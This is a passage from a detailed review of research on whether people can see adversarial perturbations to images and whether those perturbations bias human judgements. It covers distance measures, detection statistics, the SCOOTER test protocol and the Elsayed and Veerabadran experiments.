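where a and a′ are the normalised responses to the two images, the inner sum covers every position and feature in layer l, and Nₗ is the number of positions. The weights w determine how much each feature counts.

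The researchers fitted these weights to human choices. People saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The fitting procedure then adjusted the weights so that the preferred version tended to get the smaller distance. For each test patch, the researchers collected five judgements and scored a measure by the share of people who agreed with it. If four people preferred one version and one preferred the other, a measure that agreed with the majority scored 80%. A person who chose the majority's version 80% of the time and the other version 20% of the time would average 68%, so a measure can outscore a typical person without explaining why people disagree.

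LPIPS has done well on adversarial images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared it with human judgements of seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS distance and how readily people noticed the change. LPIPS did less well in other tests. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) found that, for blurred images, the network LPIPS uses agreed slightly better with human ratings without the fitted weights. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), LPIPS and people ranked several classifiers similarly on an image-matching task, but their scores sometimes differed widely. For one classifier, people made the expected match 39% of the time and LPIPS 4%.

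Adversarial examples are especially hard to measure with a distance that relies on a classifier, because their perturbations are chosen to disturb a classifier's internal responses. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler distance of this kind, computed from the last hidden layer of Inception v3. For the macaw, people just noticed scattered red dots at a median distance of 1.8 and projected gradient descent perturbations at 13.6, so changes that were equally hard to notice differed more than sevenfold by this measure. LPIPS could have the same weakness, but this experiment did not test it, and LPIPS uses several layers and fitted weights.

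It may not be possible to build a distance measure that perfectly matches human labels. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) considered a measure that always places images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the recognition problem. The proof concerns labels, so it does not apply to a measure that only predicts whether people notice a difference.

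### Small distances that change the picture

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small Lp distance guarantees that people still see the same object. They showed 399 people in the United States 25 small images each, either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, and asked them to choose one of ten labels for each image. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial examples designed to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

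| Measure and size of change | Unaltered | Designed for the classifier | Designed for people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, root mean square of about 28 levels (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, about 26 levels (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team redrew the images by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. Participants were almost as confident about these digits as others were about the originals, which suggests that they saw a different digit rather than a damaged one. For the photographs, a program made the misleading versions by lowering their SSIM while keeping the Lp distance the same. Participants were less confident about those images, so some of the lost accuracy may have occurred because the pictures had become hard to read.

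The study shows that limiting an Lp norm does not by itself preserve what people see. As Sharif and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't show that earlier adversarial examples were visible, because most attacks don't try to mislead people. The limits they tested were also large, and they acknowledged that fooling people might be impossible at lower limits. They measured whether people changed the labels they gave the images, but people can notice alterations much too small to change those labels.

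In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a multi-resolution self-ensemble under a much smaller perturbation limit of 8 levels. This type of classifier combines answers from many layers of one network, which processes the image at several resolutions. Fort found that some of the successful perturbations also seemed to change what people saw. One changed the classifier's answer from house to road, and another changed it from sea to mountain.

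His evidence about people is informal. He showed the two altered images to a lecture audience in Lausanne in November 2024, gave them a limited set of labels to choose from, and reports that most agreed with the classifier's wrong answers. He gives no counts and doesn't describe showing the unaltered pictures under the same conditions for comparison. The pictures come from a collection of tiny photographs that can be ambiguous even when unaltered. The demonstration makes it plausible that a change of 8 levels can sometimes change the perceived class, but it cannot show how often.

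### Visible changes that leave the answer fixed

Training a model to ignore every change within a limit can teach it to ignore changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by turning handwritten digits into different digits. For each digit, their program searched for a similar image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, then changed the original to match it as closely as the limit permitted. They also made 50 examples by hand for each type of limit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

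Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. With a limit of about 77 levels, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of the digits and editing by hand on 26%. With a limit of 102 levels, the rates were 37% and 88%. Both limits would be very large for a photograph, but researchers had used them to test robust digit classifiers.

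An ordinary network gave the new label on 33% of the successful 77-level examples, while a robust model trained for that limit gave it on none. Across a range of models, training with a higher limit lowered agreement with people, and even models trained for limits below about 26 levels did worse than an ordinary network.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 102 levels could move its answer away from the original label. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model kept the original label 96% of the time, but its answer matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its answer matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same. Calling this accuracy assumes that the right answer also stays the same, which was false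 for many of these digits.

Borji's large perturbations produce the same kind of failure without robust training. They reduce photographs to coloured noise while a classifier's answer stays the same. In his pilot, participants recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs, 63% when the perturbation had a root mean square of at least 23 levels, and 8% at about 74 levels. The 8% figure comes from 12 judgements and has a 95% interval of 0 to 25%.

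Borji also compared these images with random noise of the same L2 size. The second network, which had recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, recognised only 14.5% of the noisy ones. The order reversed on larger photographs, where CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, recognised 33% of the adversarial images and 61% of the noisy ones at the largest L2 size. Both recognisers are stand-ins for people, and the pilot was too small to separate the two kinds of change. Still, L2 distance is evidently a poor guide to how much recognisable content is left.

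### Whether attackers need invisibility

Much of the concern with visibility assumes that an attacker must hide the change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where this was true and found no compelling example. They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally needs to keep the match watchable while evading copyright software, and viewers will put up with cropping or a strange border. A spammer needs to deliver an advertisement but can design the image from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can present anything to its camera.

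The most common example in the research literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car misreads, though researchers have also used visible stickers. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Every classifier they surveyed made some errors on ordinary images, so an attacker could also submit unaltered pictures until the classifier got one wrong. When they drew a single line at a random angle across handwritten digits, a leading robust model typically made an error within six attempts.

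They accepted that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can go undetected for longer. But they argued that an attacker who cannot achieve perfect invisibility will usually accept some visibility, so a defence that works only against tiny changes offers little security. This argument depends on the examples they considered, and there could still be a case that requires invisibility.

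The same paper defends small limits on other grounds. Goodfellow, one of its co-authors, had intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If a photograph shows a panda, researchers can assume that every image within a small enough distance of it also shows a panda, and can therefore test a classifier on a vast number of new images without asking anyone to label them. Studying such perturbations can also reveal how networks work, whether or not an attacker would use them. For this purpose the limit only has to keep the label the same. A limit of one level out of 255 almost certainly does, while a limit of 102 levels on a handwritten digit often does not.

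Gilmer and colleagues objected that success on the toy problem had not carried over to other kinds of attack. Defences also proved hard to evaluate. Checking whether a perturbation stays within the limit is simple, but finding the most damaging one is generally computationally intractable, so researchers rely on approximate searches that can miss it. By 2018, later work had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Even the simple check can go wrong. Fort wrote his note because another team's program, meant to stay within 8 levels of the original image, measured each round of changes from the previous altered image instead, so the perturbations could reach 160 levels after 20 rounds.

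## Testing whether people can see the change

When a paper calls a perturbation imperceptible, the word could mean any of three things. People may be unable to see the change even when they look for it. They may be able to see it but not notice it unless warned. Or they may see it clearly and still recognise the object. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early test of whether people can recognize altered images. The researchers showed 349 people original and altered handwritten digits and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. People could still read the great majority of the altered digits. But the test didn't measure whether they could see the changes, since someone who saw every altered pixel could have given the same answers. Elsayed and colleagues used a different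 kind of experiment to test whether a perturbation influences the label people choose.

Unprompted noticing is the hardest of the three to test, because asking about alterations tells people to look for them. A researcher would have to give people another task, such as sorting photographs by subject, and ask only afterwards whether anything had looked odd. Each person could take part only once, because the question would alert them to possible alterations. In the studies of photographs below, the task itself made clear that some images might be altered, so the results probably overestimate how often an unsuspecting person would notice a change.

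### Yes-or-no tests

In the simplest detection test, participants see one image at a time and judge whether it has been altered. This resembles coming across an adversarial image without having the original. Their answers depend on both what they can see and how readily they say "altered". Cautious participants don't report changes they half see, while suspicious ones catch more changes but also flag unaltered photographs.

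Psychologists separate eyesight from caution with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of altered images that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people flag both kinds equally often and cannot tell them apart. The formula assumes that people's impressions of how altered an image looks follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of image.

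Suppose people flag 42% of altered images, so that z(hit rate) is −0.20. If they also flag 10% of unaltered images, z(false-alarm rate) is −1.28 and d′ is −0.20 + 1.28, or about 1.1. If they flag 42% of the unaltered images too, d′ is 0. A 42% hit rate can therefore reflect fairly good detection or none. The last column of the table shows how often these people would be expected to pick the altered image from a pair, based on the same bell curves.

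| Unaltered images flagged | d′ if people flag 42% of altered images | Predicted success with a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.85 | 90% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 78% |
| 25% | 0.47 | 63% |
| 42% | 0 | 50% |

The 42% comes from a real study by Zhao and colleagues, who tested the visibility of M-Attack-V2, their attack on commercial vision-language models. They showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order. With a perturbation limit of 16 levels, participants flagged 42% of the altered images, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that 58% pass a human check even when people are looking for perturbations. But participants also passed 98% of the unaltered images, a false-alarm rate of only 2%. That puts them in the top row of the table, which means they could often see the difference but were cautious about saying so.

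At a limit of 8 levels, participants flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the unaltered ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.88 and a predicted success rate of 73% at picking the altered image from a pair. Smaller perturbations were much harder to see but still visible.

These values of d′ are rough, because Zhao and colleagues report averages over 10 "user groups" without giving the number of people in each, and because a false-alarm rate of 2% amounts to half an image per set of 25. Raising or lowering that rate by its reported standard deviation would put d′ at the 16-level limit anywhere between 1.6 and 2.45, which is still well above 0.

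In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), people do seem to have been unable to detect the change. Ten graduate students watched videos of two simulated control tasks and judged whether an attacker had interfered. They flagged 32.4% of the sequences with a subtle attack and 34.2% of those with no attack, so d′ was about −0.05. They also flagged 81.4% of the sequences with a cruder attack, which shows that they could do the task. The subtle attack had a higher flag rate than M-Attack-V2 at 8 levels, but it was harder to detect because participants flagged unattacked sequences about as often. With only ten participants, the estimate is imprecise, and it concerns videos of simulations, not photographs.

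### Pairs, forced choices and flicker

People can detect a change more easily when they see the original beside the altered image. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) showed 35 people 240 pairs of images for five seconds each. Participants then clicked "Identical" or "Different", with no time limit. A third of the pairs were identical, to measure the false-alarm rate, and participants almost always answered "Identical" for these.

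The other pairs compared two ways of altering a photograph. A standard attack changed pixels all over the image, while a modified version changed only areas where the grey values varied widely, such as foliage or fine texture. Participants answered "Identical" much more often for the modified version, as expected from masking. The result does not establish which perturbation limit is safe, because the program had no practical limit on the total change. It altered the image in steps of about one level until Inception v3 assigned 99% confidence to the wrong label.

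Göpfert and colleagues also tested whether participants answered "Identical" more than half the time, treating 50% as the result of guessing. That is the wrong threshold for invisibility, because people who could not see a change would answer "Identical" as often as they do for pairs that really are identical, which in this study was nearly always. The researchers also compared answers for changed pairs with answers for identical pairs, which is more informative.

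*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports a much larger same-or-different test. The researchers designed perturbations to disturb responses in a visual area of the brain, then tested whether people could see them. Fifty people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gave about 138,000 answers, with up to ten seconds for each. At one perturbation strength they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Because the researchers also measured false detections, this is far better evidence that the perturbations were nearly invisible than a low hit rate alone would be. Even so, a score of 51% could mean that people sometimes saw the change. With 10,000 independent answers, for example, the standard error would be half a percentage point, so 51%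 would be two standard errors above guessing.

In a forced choice, participants know that one of two images is altered and must say which. They can't answer "neither", so differences in caution have little effect on their scores. People also often do better than they expect when they have to act on a hunch. Suppose someone is sure of the answer in 4 pairs out of 100, and has a vague hunch about the other 96 that is right 65% of the time. This person scores about 66% in a forced choice. If the test adds the option "both look clean" and the person uses it whenever unsure, the score falls to 4%.

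In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested whether people could spot an adversarial patch they had developed, a perturbation confined to one part of the picture and covering 14% of it. Their program does not cap the size of the change but steers large changes towards textured areas and keeps each pixel's base colour. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom knew about adversarial examples, each saw 20 pairs of a clean and an altered image. They could answer that the left image was adversarial, that the right one was, that both looked clean or that both looked adversarial. Participants identified the new patch in 4.2% of pairs (about 12 of 280 answers) and a comparison patch with a limit of 16 levels in 94.5%.

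The contrast is large enough to show that the new patch is much less conspicuous, but not that people could not see it. Participants with only a faint suspicion could answer "Both look clean", although that was never the right answer. The obvious patches in half of the pairs may also have taught participants to expect something equally obvious and dismiss slighter differences. It would be useful to check how often participants picked the clean image by mistake. If they picked it about as often as the altered one, the 4.2% would be consistent with guessing. If they almost never picked it, even this low figure would suggest that some patches were visible.

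Alternating the two images in the same place on the screen is a stricter test than showing them side by side, because any difference appears as flicker, which people notice far more easily. A blank screen between the images hides most of the flicker and makes the task much harder. Alternation is suitable for testing a claim that nobody could see the change under any conditions. It is too strict for predicting whether people will notice the change in ordinary use, where they seldom have the original to compare.

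### The same limit with different results

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran a yes-or-no test with 330 people recruited online. Each person judged 50 images made from ten photographs of birds. Each photograph appeared unaltered and with perturbation limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They flagged more than half of the images at 4 levels and over 80% at 8.

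At the same limit of 8 levels, Zhao and colleagues' participants flagged only 27.4%. Part of the gap may come from the images, because different attacks produce different patterns within the same limit. But Redgrave and Czajka also prepared their participants by showing them an example at 8 levels, so they knew what to look for, and then one at 1 level to warn them that some changes would be hard to spot. Four out of five images in the test were altered, so anyone who noticed this had a reason to answer "altered" when in doubt. Because every bird appeared in five versions, participants could also compare a picture with one they remembered.

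Differences in how readily people call an image altered could alone produce a gap of this size. A person with a d′ of 0.88, the value for Zhao and colleagues' participants at 8 levels, would flag 81% of altered images if they also flagged half of the unaltered ones. Checking whether something like this happened requires the false-alarm rate, which Redgrave and Czajka give only as a point on a graph, so readers can't calculate an exact d′ from their paper. The rise in detection from 1 level to 8 is more certain, because the same people answered the same question about the same birds.

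Redgrave and Czajka concluded that at 8 levels, even untrained operators could identify the cause of a model's failure in the vast majority of cases. Their participants had no professional training, but they had seen two examples and knew they were looking for altered images. An operator watching a stream of ordinary pictures has neither advantage. The low detection rate at 1 level is more likely to apply to such an operator, since people who miss a change while looking for it are unlikely to notice it when they are not. This result also lends some support to Carlini and Wagner's untested claim that nobody can see a one-level change.

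The other images in a test can also affect the result when participants must select a fixed number, because each selection leaves one fewer for the rest. In a second study, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels. They told participants that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants selected 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2.

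From the description, all 40 images were altered, so the instruction was false and the study could not measure false alarms. Since everyone had to select 20 of the 40, the four percentages had to average 50%. Replacing AnyAttack with a subtler attack would have raised the other three percentages, even though their images stayed the same. The study ranks the attacks by how conspicuous they are, but the 32% is not a detection rate.

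The effect of expertise is harder to judge because none of these studies compared specialists with other people on the same images. Göpfert and colleagues remark that people quickly learn to recognise the patterns typical of a particular network after seeing a number of examples. Practice may therefore matter more than training in computer science. The median participant in the large Mechanical Turk study gave 1,638 answers, and so had far more practice than Zhao and colleagues' participants, who had 50 images.

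Participants in online tests also use their own screens and choose their own viewing distance, and software can alter the image before it is displayed. A browser that resizes the image blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken a fine perturbation, and a website that recompresses it can remove part of the perturbation. If few participants notice the change, the reason may be that the image they saw no longer contained the full perturbation, and that image might no longer fool the model.

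### SCOOTER, a proposed standard test

*How Real Is Real?* (2024) criticised research on unrestricted adversarial examples because few papers test people, and none of those that do offers statistically significant results. Unrestricted examples have no perturbation limit, so an attacker might recolour a wall or have an image generator redraw the scene. The paper outlined a standard test for such images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues developed the test in full in *SCOOTER* (2025) and tried it on six attacks with 346 people.

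Participants first take a colour-vision test and must then pick out the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. In the main part, they rate 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are unaltered photographs and fifty come from the attack under study. The other six are attention checks. Three of these are badly damaged pictures, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more checks is excluded. Fazlija and colleagues preferred a five-point scale to a yes-or-no question because it distinguishes mild suspicion from certainty.

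Fazlija and colleagues' most useful contribution is their use of an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the person claiming that a change is invisible. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data show a difference. A small or careless study will often fail to show one even when people can see the change, so "no significant difference" is poor evidence of invisibility. To pass the equivalence test, the average ratings of altered and unaltered images must differ by no more than 0.2 points, and the data must be precise enough to rule out a larger difference in either direction. The researchers based the 0.2 on how much the average for unaltered images varied when they simulated smaller samples of participants.

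None of the six attacks came close to staying within the permitted margin. The least noticeable, AdvPP, had an average rating of −0.52, against 0.59 for the unaltered photographs in the same experiment, a difference more than five times the margin. The most noticeable, NCF, averaged −1.69 against 1.03. AdvPP fooled the classifier with only 8% of the images, and NCF with 92%. The classifier was a robust model trained for a limit of 4 levels, and Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that it may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary model would.

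An image's rating can also depend on the other images shown with it. In four of the experiments, unaltered photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03. In the experiments with AdvPP and ACA, both relatively subtle attacks, photographs from the same collection averaged only 0.59 and 0.72. Participants in these two experiments also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Subtle alterations apparently made people suspicious of real photographs, so a false-alarm rate from one study cannot be applied to another.

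A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, mostly in payments to participants. Fazlija and colleagues tried using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in place of the participants, for less than $5. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to about 90% of the images from the three recolouring attacks but to only 29% of those from AdvPP, so it did worst on the attack that was hardest for people. A set of automatic quality scores was even more misleading and ranked NCF best overall.

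SCOOTER has its own weaknesses. It admits only desktop users but does not control their screens. Of the 599 people invited, only 346 provided usable results, and many failed the colour test, apparently because they weren't paying attention. A more serious weakness is that it relies on averages. If 95% of an attack's images looked exactly like real photographs and the other 5% looked so wrong that their ratings fell by three points, the average would drop by only 0.15 and the attack could pass.

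The test also compares altered images with photographs in general, never with their own originals. ACA, for example, produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the photographs it starts from. Such an attack could pass if its pictures looked natural, even though anyone could tell them from the originals. This standard is sensible for an attacker whose victims never see the original, but passing it does not show that the perturbation is invisible. Fazlija and colleagues did not test perturbations with pixel limits, although most of their procedure would also work for those.

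### What a paper would have to report

"Imperceptible" can mean several things, and it counts as a finding only if the claim is specified and the test fits it. If the claim is that people cannot tell the original from the altered image, participants should face a forced choice between the two, with no "both look clean" option. If the claim is that an altered image does not look altered when seen alone, participants should judge single images, and the paper should report the false-alarm rate beside the hit rate. If the claim is that people do not notice the change, participants should not know what the study is about.

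The paper also needs to describe the test closely enough for others to repeat it. It should give the perturbation limit in pixel levels, the share of images that were altered, the viewing time, the size of the picture on the screen and, where possible, the viewing distance. It should also explain how the researchers chose the images and what participants read and saw beforehand. The researchers should run the classifier on the same files that participants saw, to make sure that saving or resizing did not remove the perturbation. They should also include some plainly visible alterations, because a failure to detect subtle changes means little if participants would have missed obvious ones too. It is safer to show these in a separate block, so that participants do not judge the subtle changes against them.

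Finally, the researchers should decide in advance the largest effect they will treat as no effect, and collect enough answers to rule out a larger one. Suppose they choose 55% correct in a forced choice, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.18. Even if participants scored exactly 50%, excluding 55% with the usual equivalence test would take about 270 independent answers. Dutta and Zhang had 280 answers for their patch, but each participant gave ten, and answers from one person are not independent. Results for individual images matter too, because average accuracy can be close to guessing even when an attack leaves visible traces in one picture out of twenty.

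## Whether the changes sway human judgement

To find out whether adversarial perturbations affect what people think a picture shows, researchers have to ask about the object and check whether answers shift towards the target class, the wrong label that the designer chose. Testing whether people can detect a perturbation is not enough, because they may see it and ignore it, or miss it and still be swayed. Small perturbations shift answers only slightly. Perturbations designed using a robust model have much larger effects, but it is less clear that people who change their answers in response are making a mistake.

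### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues seated 38 people 61 cm from a screen and showed them one picture at a time for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten random high-contrast patterns followed, each for 20 milliseconds, to cut short the processing of the image. Participants then had just over two seconds to press one of two buttons, choosing between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. People make mistakes with even ordinary photographs when they see them this briefly, so a weak influence can show up as a change in their error rate. The short exposure also leaves the brain little time for feedback processing, which the networks in the study lacked.

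Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, so the experiment relied on transfer from neural networks. Elsayed and colleagues designed each perturbation against ten networks and used the image only if it fooled all ten. They also added a layer to the front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze. The layer blurred the picture increasingly towards the edges, based on measurements of macaque vision and the participants' distance from the screen. Without it, a perturbation might have depended on fine detail that people looking at the centre could not see. Each perturbation, limited to 32 levels, pushed the image towards the other animal or vegetable in its pair.

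People would probably make more mistakes with any picture that had a strong perturbation added. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version is just as strong and contains the same patterns, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two further networks, reserved for testing, in at most 1.5% of cases. If people make more errors with the upright version than with the flipped one, the strength of the perturbation cannot be the reason. The table shows how many of the study's participants did worse on the adversarial images.

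| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The flipped control does not rule out that an upright perturbation might hide the features that matter, such as a dog's muzzle, while a flipped one covers something unimportant. People would then make more errors without being drawn towards the target class. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with a condition in which both answers were wrong. In a cat-or-dog session, for example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly higher limit of 40 levels. If the perturbation only made the aeroplane harder to see, people should choose "dog" and "cat" equally often. Instead, they chose the target class more than half the time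 in all three groups, with the strongest bias for spiders and snakes and the weakest for vegetables. The bias was clear in quick responses but not statistically significant in slow ones.

This condition shows that the perturbations carry some information about the target class that people can use. Some of the extra errors in the main condition could still be due to hidden features.

The 2018 paper shows its error rates only in a bar graph. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) present the same experiment again as Experiment 1 of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimate that the adversarial perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones. This is not a replication, since the 38 participants are the same.

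Veerabadran and colleagues ran a new version of the cat-or-dog choice with 50 other people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% in the control condition. Most people still saw the right animal, which supports Elsayed and colleagues' assumption that the perturbations had not changed what the pictures showed. Elsayed and colleagues had offered little evidence for this beyond inviting readers to look at the examples and surveying 13 people about one altered spider. (Four of the six participants who glimpsed that spider called it a snake, compared with one of the four who glimpsed the original.) But because the perturbations still raised the error rate without a time limit, time pressure cannot explain the whole effect. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of it may come from perturbations that obscure useful parts of the picture.

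### Two versions of one photograph

Perturbations of 32 levels are large by the standards of the field. In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Because both versions show the same object, even a faint influence from the perturbation can affect the choice.

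The participants used their own computers, so picture size and viewing angle could vary, and each perturbation was designed to work under random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. The examples in the table use cats, but each experiment had four target classes or pairs of classes, with about 100 people for each.

| Experiment | Participants | First image | Second image | Choice of the predicted image, averaged over all limits (95% interval) |
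|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat, altered to be more cat-like to the networks | The same cat, altered to be less cat-like | 53–55% |
| 3 | 396 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, with that perturbation flipped left to right | 55–57% |
| 4 | 389 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% |

In all three experiments, people's choices matched the networks' predictions more often than expected by chance, and this bias grew with the perturbation limit. It was statistically reliable even at a limit of 2 levels.

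The result of Experiment 2 has a simple alternative explanation. If one perturbation sharpens the cat and the other blurs it, people could choose the sharper picture and agree with the networks by accident. Experiment 3 keeps the amount of change equal by flipping the perturbation, but the same change can be easier to see in one position than in another. In a control experiment, the images perturbed towards the target class looked more distorted than the flipped ones, but Veerabadran and colleagues report that distortion did not explain people's choices.

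Experiment 4 addresses these explanations by asking participants to choose the more cat-like image in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Suppose someone always picks the sharper of the two images, which happens to be the one perturbed towards "cat". That choice agrees with the networks when the question is about cats and disagrees when it is about trucks, so the person scores 50% over both questions. To do better, people have to choose differently depending on the question.

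A participant might have to decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood such an odd question in different ways. Confusion would make answers more random and pull the score towards 50%, so it cannot produce a bias in the predicted direction. But the question does limit what we can conclude about everyday perception, because it prompts people to look for traces of a cat when they would otherwise have no reason to. The researchers also told participants that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task, so some may have tried to guess the machine's answer.

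The effect might also come from a few images in which the perturbation left a visible detail, such as a cat-like outline in a patch of clear sky. Veerabadran and colleagues looked at the bias for each image in Experiment 4 and found no sign that a few images accounted for the average. They also found no evidence that people responded more strongly to more conspicuous perturbations, as measured by a version of structural similarity. Neither check is conclusive, because both are null results and structural similarity is an imperfect guide to what people notice. However, any such detail would have to be very faint in a perturbation of 2 levels.

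These results concern the direction of people's choices and don't show that the perturbations worked without people's awareness. The control experiment on distortion suggests that some perturbations were visible, and someone who noticed a faint texture around the omelette could have used it to answer.

### The difference between a bias and a mistake

In Experiment 4, when the changes were limited to 2 levels, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A neural network that was not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%.

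The human result is reliable because the experiment was large. Each person completed 96 scored trials. If these were divided evenly among the four limits, each person made 24 choices at the 2-level limit. Chance alone would lead them to pick the predicted image 12 times, and a rate of 52% adds only half a choice. But the 389 people together made about 9,300 choices, so chance alone would usually shift the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. Researchers would need about 5,000 trials from a single person to have a good chance of detecting the same bias.

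A rate of 52% could mean that people lean very slightly towards the predicted image every time, or that they see a clear difference in 4% of the pairs and guess in the rest. By the same arithmetic, the network's rate corresponds to a clear difference in about 71% of the pairs. Inattentive participants also push the human rate towards 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor, and they ended the task for anyone who failed the attention checks.

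A person is biased if the perturbation makes the target class somewhat more likely to win a close choice. To misclassify the picture, the person must prefer the target class to the object that is plainly there, which takes a much larger shift. The classifier's logits and softmax formula can illustrate this, although nobody claims that the brain works this way. Suppose "omelette" leads "cat" by 9.2 in a person's impression of a picture, which corresponds to a 99.99% probability of "omelette". A perturbation that raises "cat" by 0.08 cuts the lead to 9.12. Asked what the picture shows, the person would still answer "omelette" with a probability of 99.99%.

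Now the person has to choose whether this picture or another version of the same omelette looks more like a cat. Both pictures give the same strong impression of an omelette, so that impression does not help the person choose. The remaining difference of 0.08 gives the altered picture a 52% chance of being chosen. The same small shift can therefore bias a comparison without changing what people call the object.

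Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to name the object in single adversarial images. People made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels. The images therefore do not fool people as they fool machines, though they do have some effect on people.

Several differences between people and networks could account for the gap. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people learn from a much richer environment than a collection of photographs, and use their eyes for many purposes besides labelling. Ordinary classifiers also have no explicit representation of depth or separate objects, and they process an image in one direction, while the visual cortex has many feedback connections. Other researchers have found that networks become somewhat more resistant when they are trained on more data or on several tasks, or are built with feedback connections. The human experiments did not vary any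 of these factors, so they cannot show which ones protect people.

Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. Neither team tested this. Their experiments used physical categories such as cats, bottles and vegetables, and the changes influenced people's choices when the obvious basis for deciding had been removed. A voter looking at a photograph can judge by a familiar face, a party and a caption, and nobody yet knows whether a faint perturbation would make any difference.

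### Which networks predict people's choices better

Whether an adversarial change influences people as well as networks might depend on how the network is built. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two types of network that were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture and combines their results in later layers, a design partly inspired by the visual system. A self-attention network divides the picture into patches and can relate any patch directly to any other, which resembles the visual system much less.

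When about 380 people repeated the task of Experiment 4, they chose the predicted image 51.5% of the time for the convolutional networks and 52.5% for the self-attention networks. Both rates were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. The shared bias therefore does not depend on the network's layout closely resembling the brain's. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks learned to use.

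In Experiment 5, 396 people compared pairs of images that had been perturbed towards the same class, with a limit of 16 levels. Each type of network was used to perturb one image in the pair. When asked which image looked more like the class, such as which was more cat-like, people chose the self-attention version about 60 to 63% of the time. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges and followed the contours of the picture more closely, and people tended to choose the image whose perturbation had stronger edges. The self-attention networks also relied somewhat more on shape to classify pictures, as people do.

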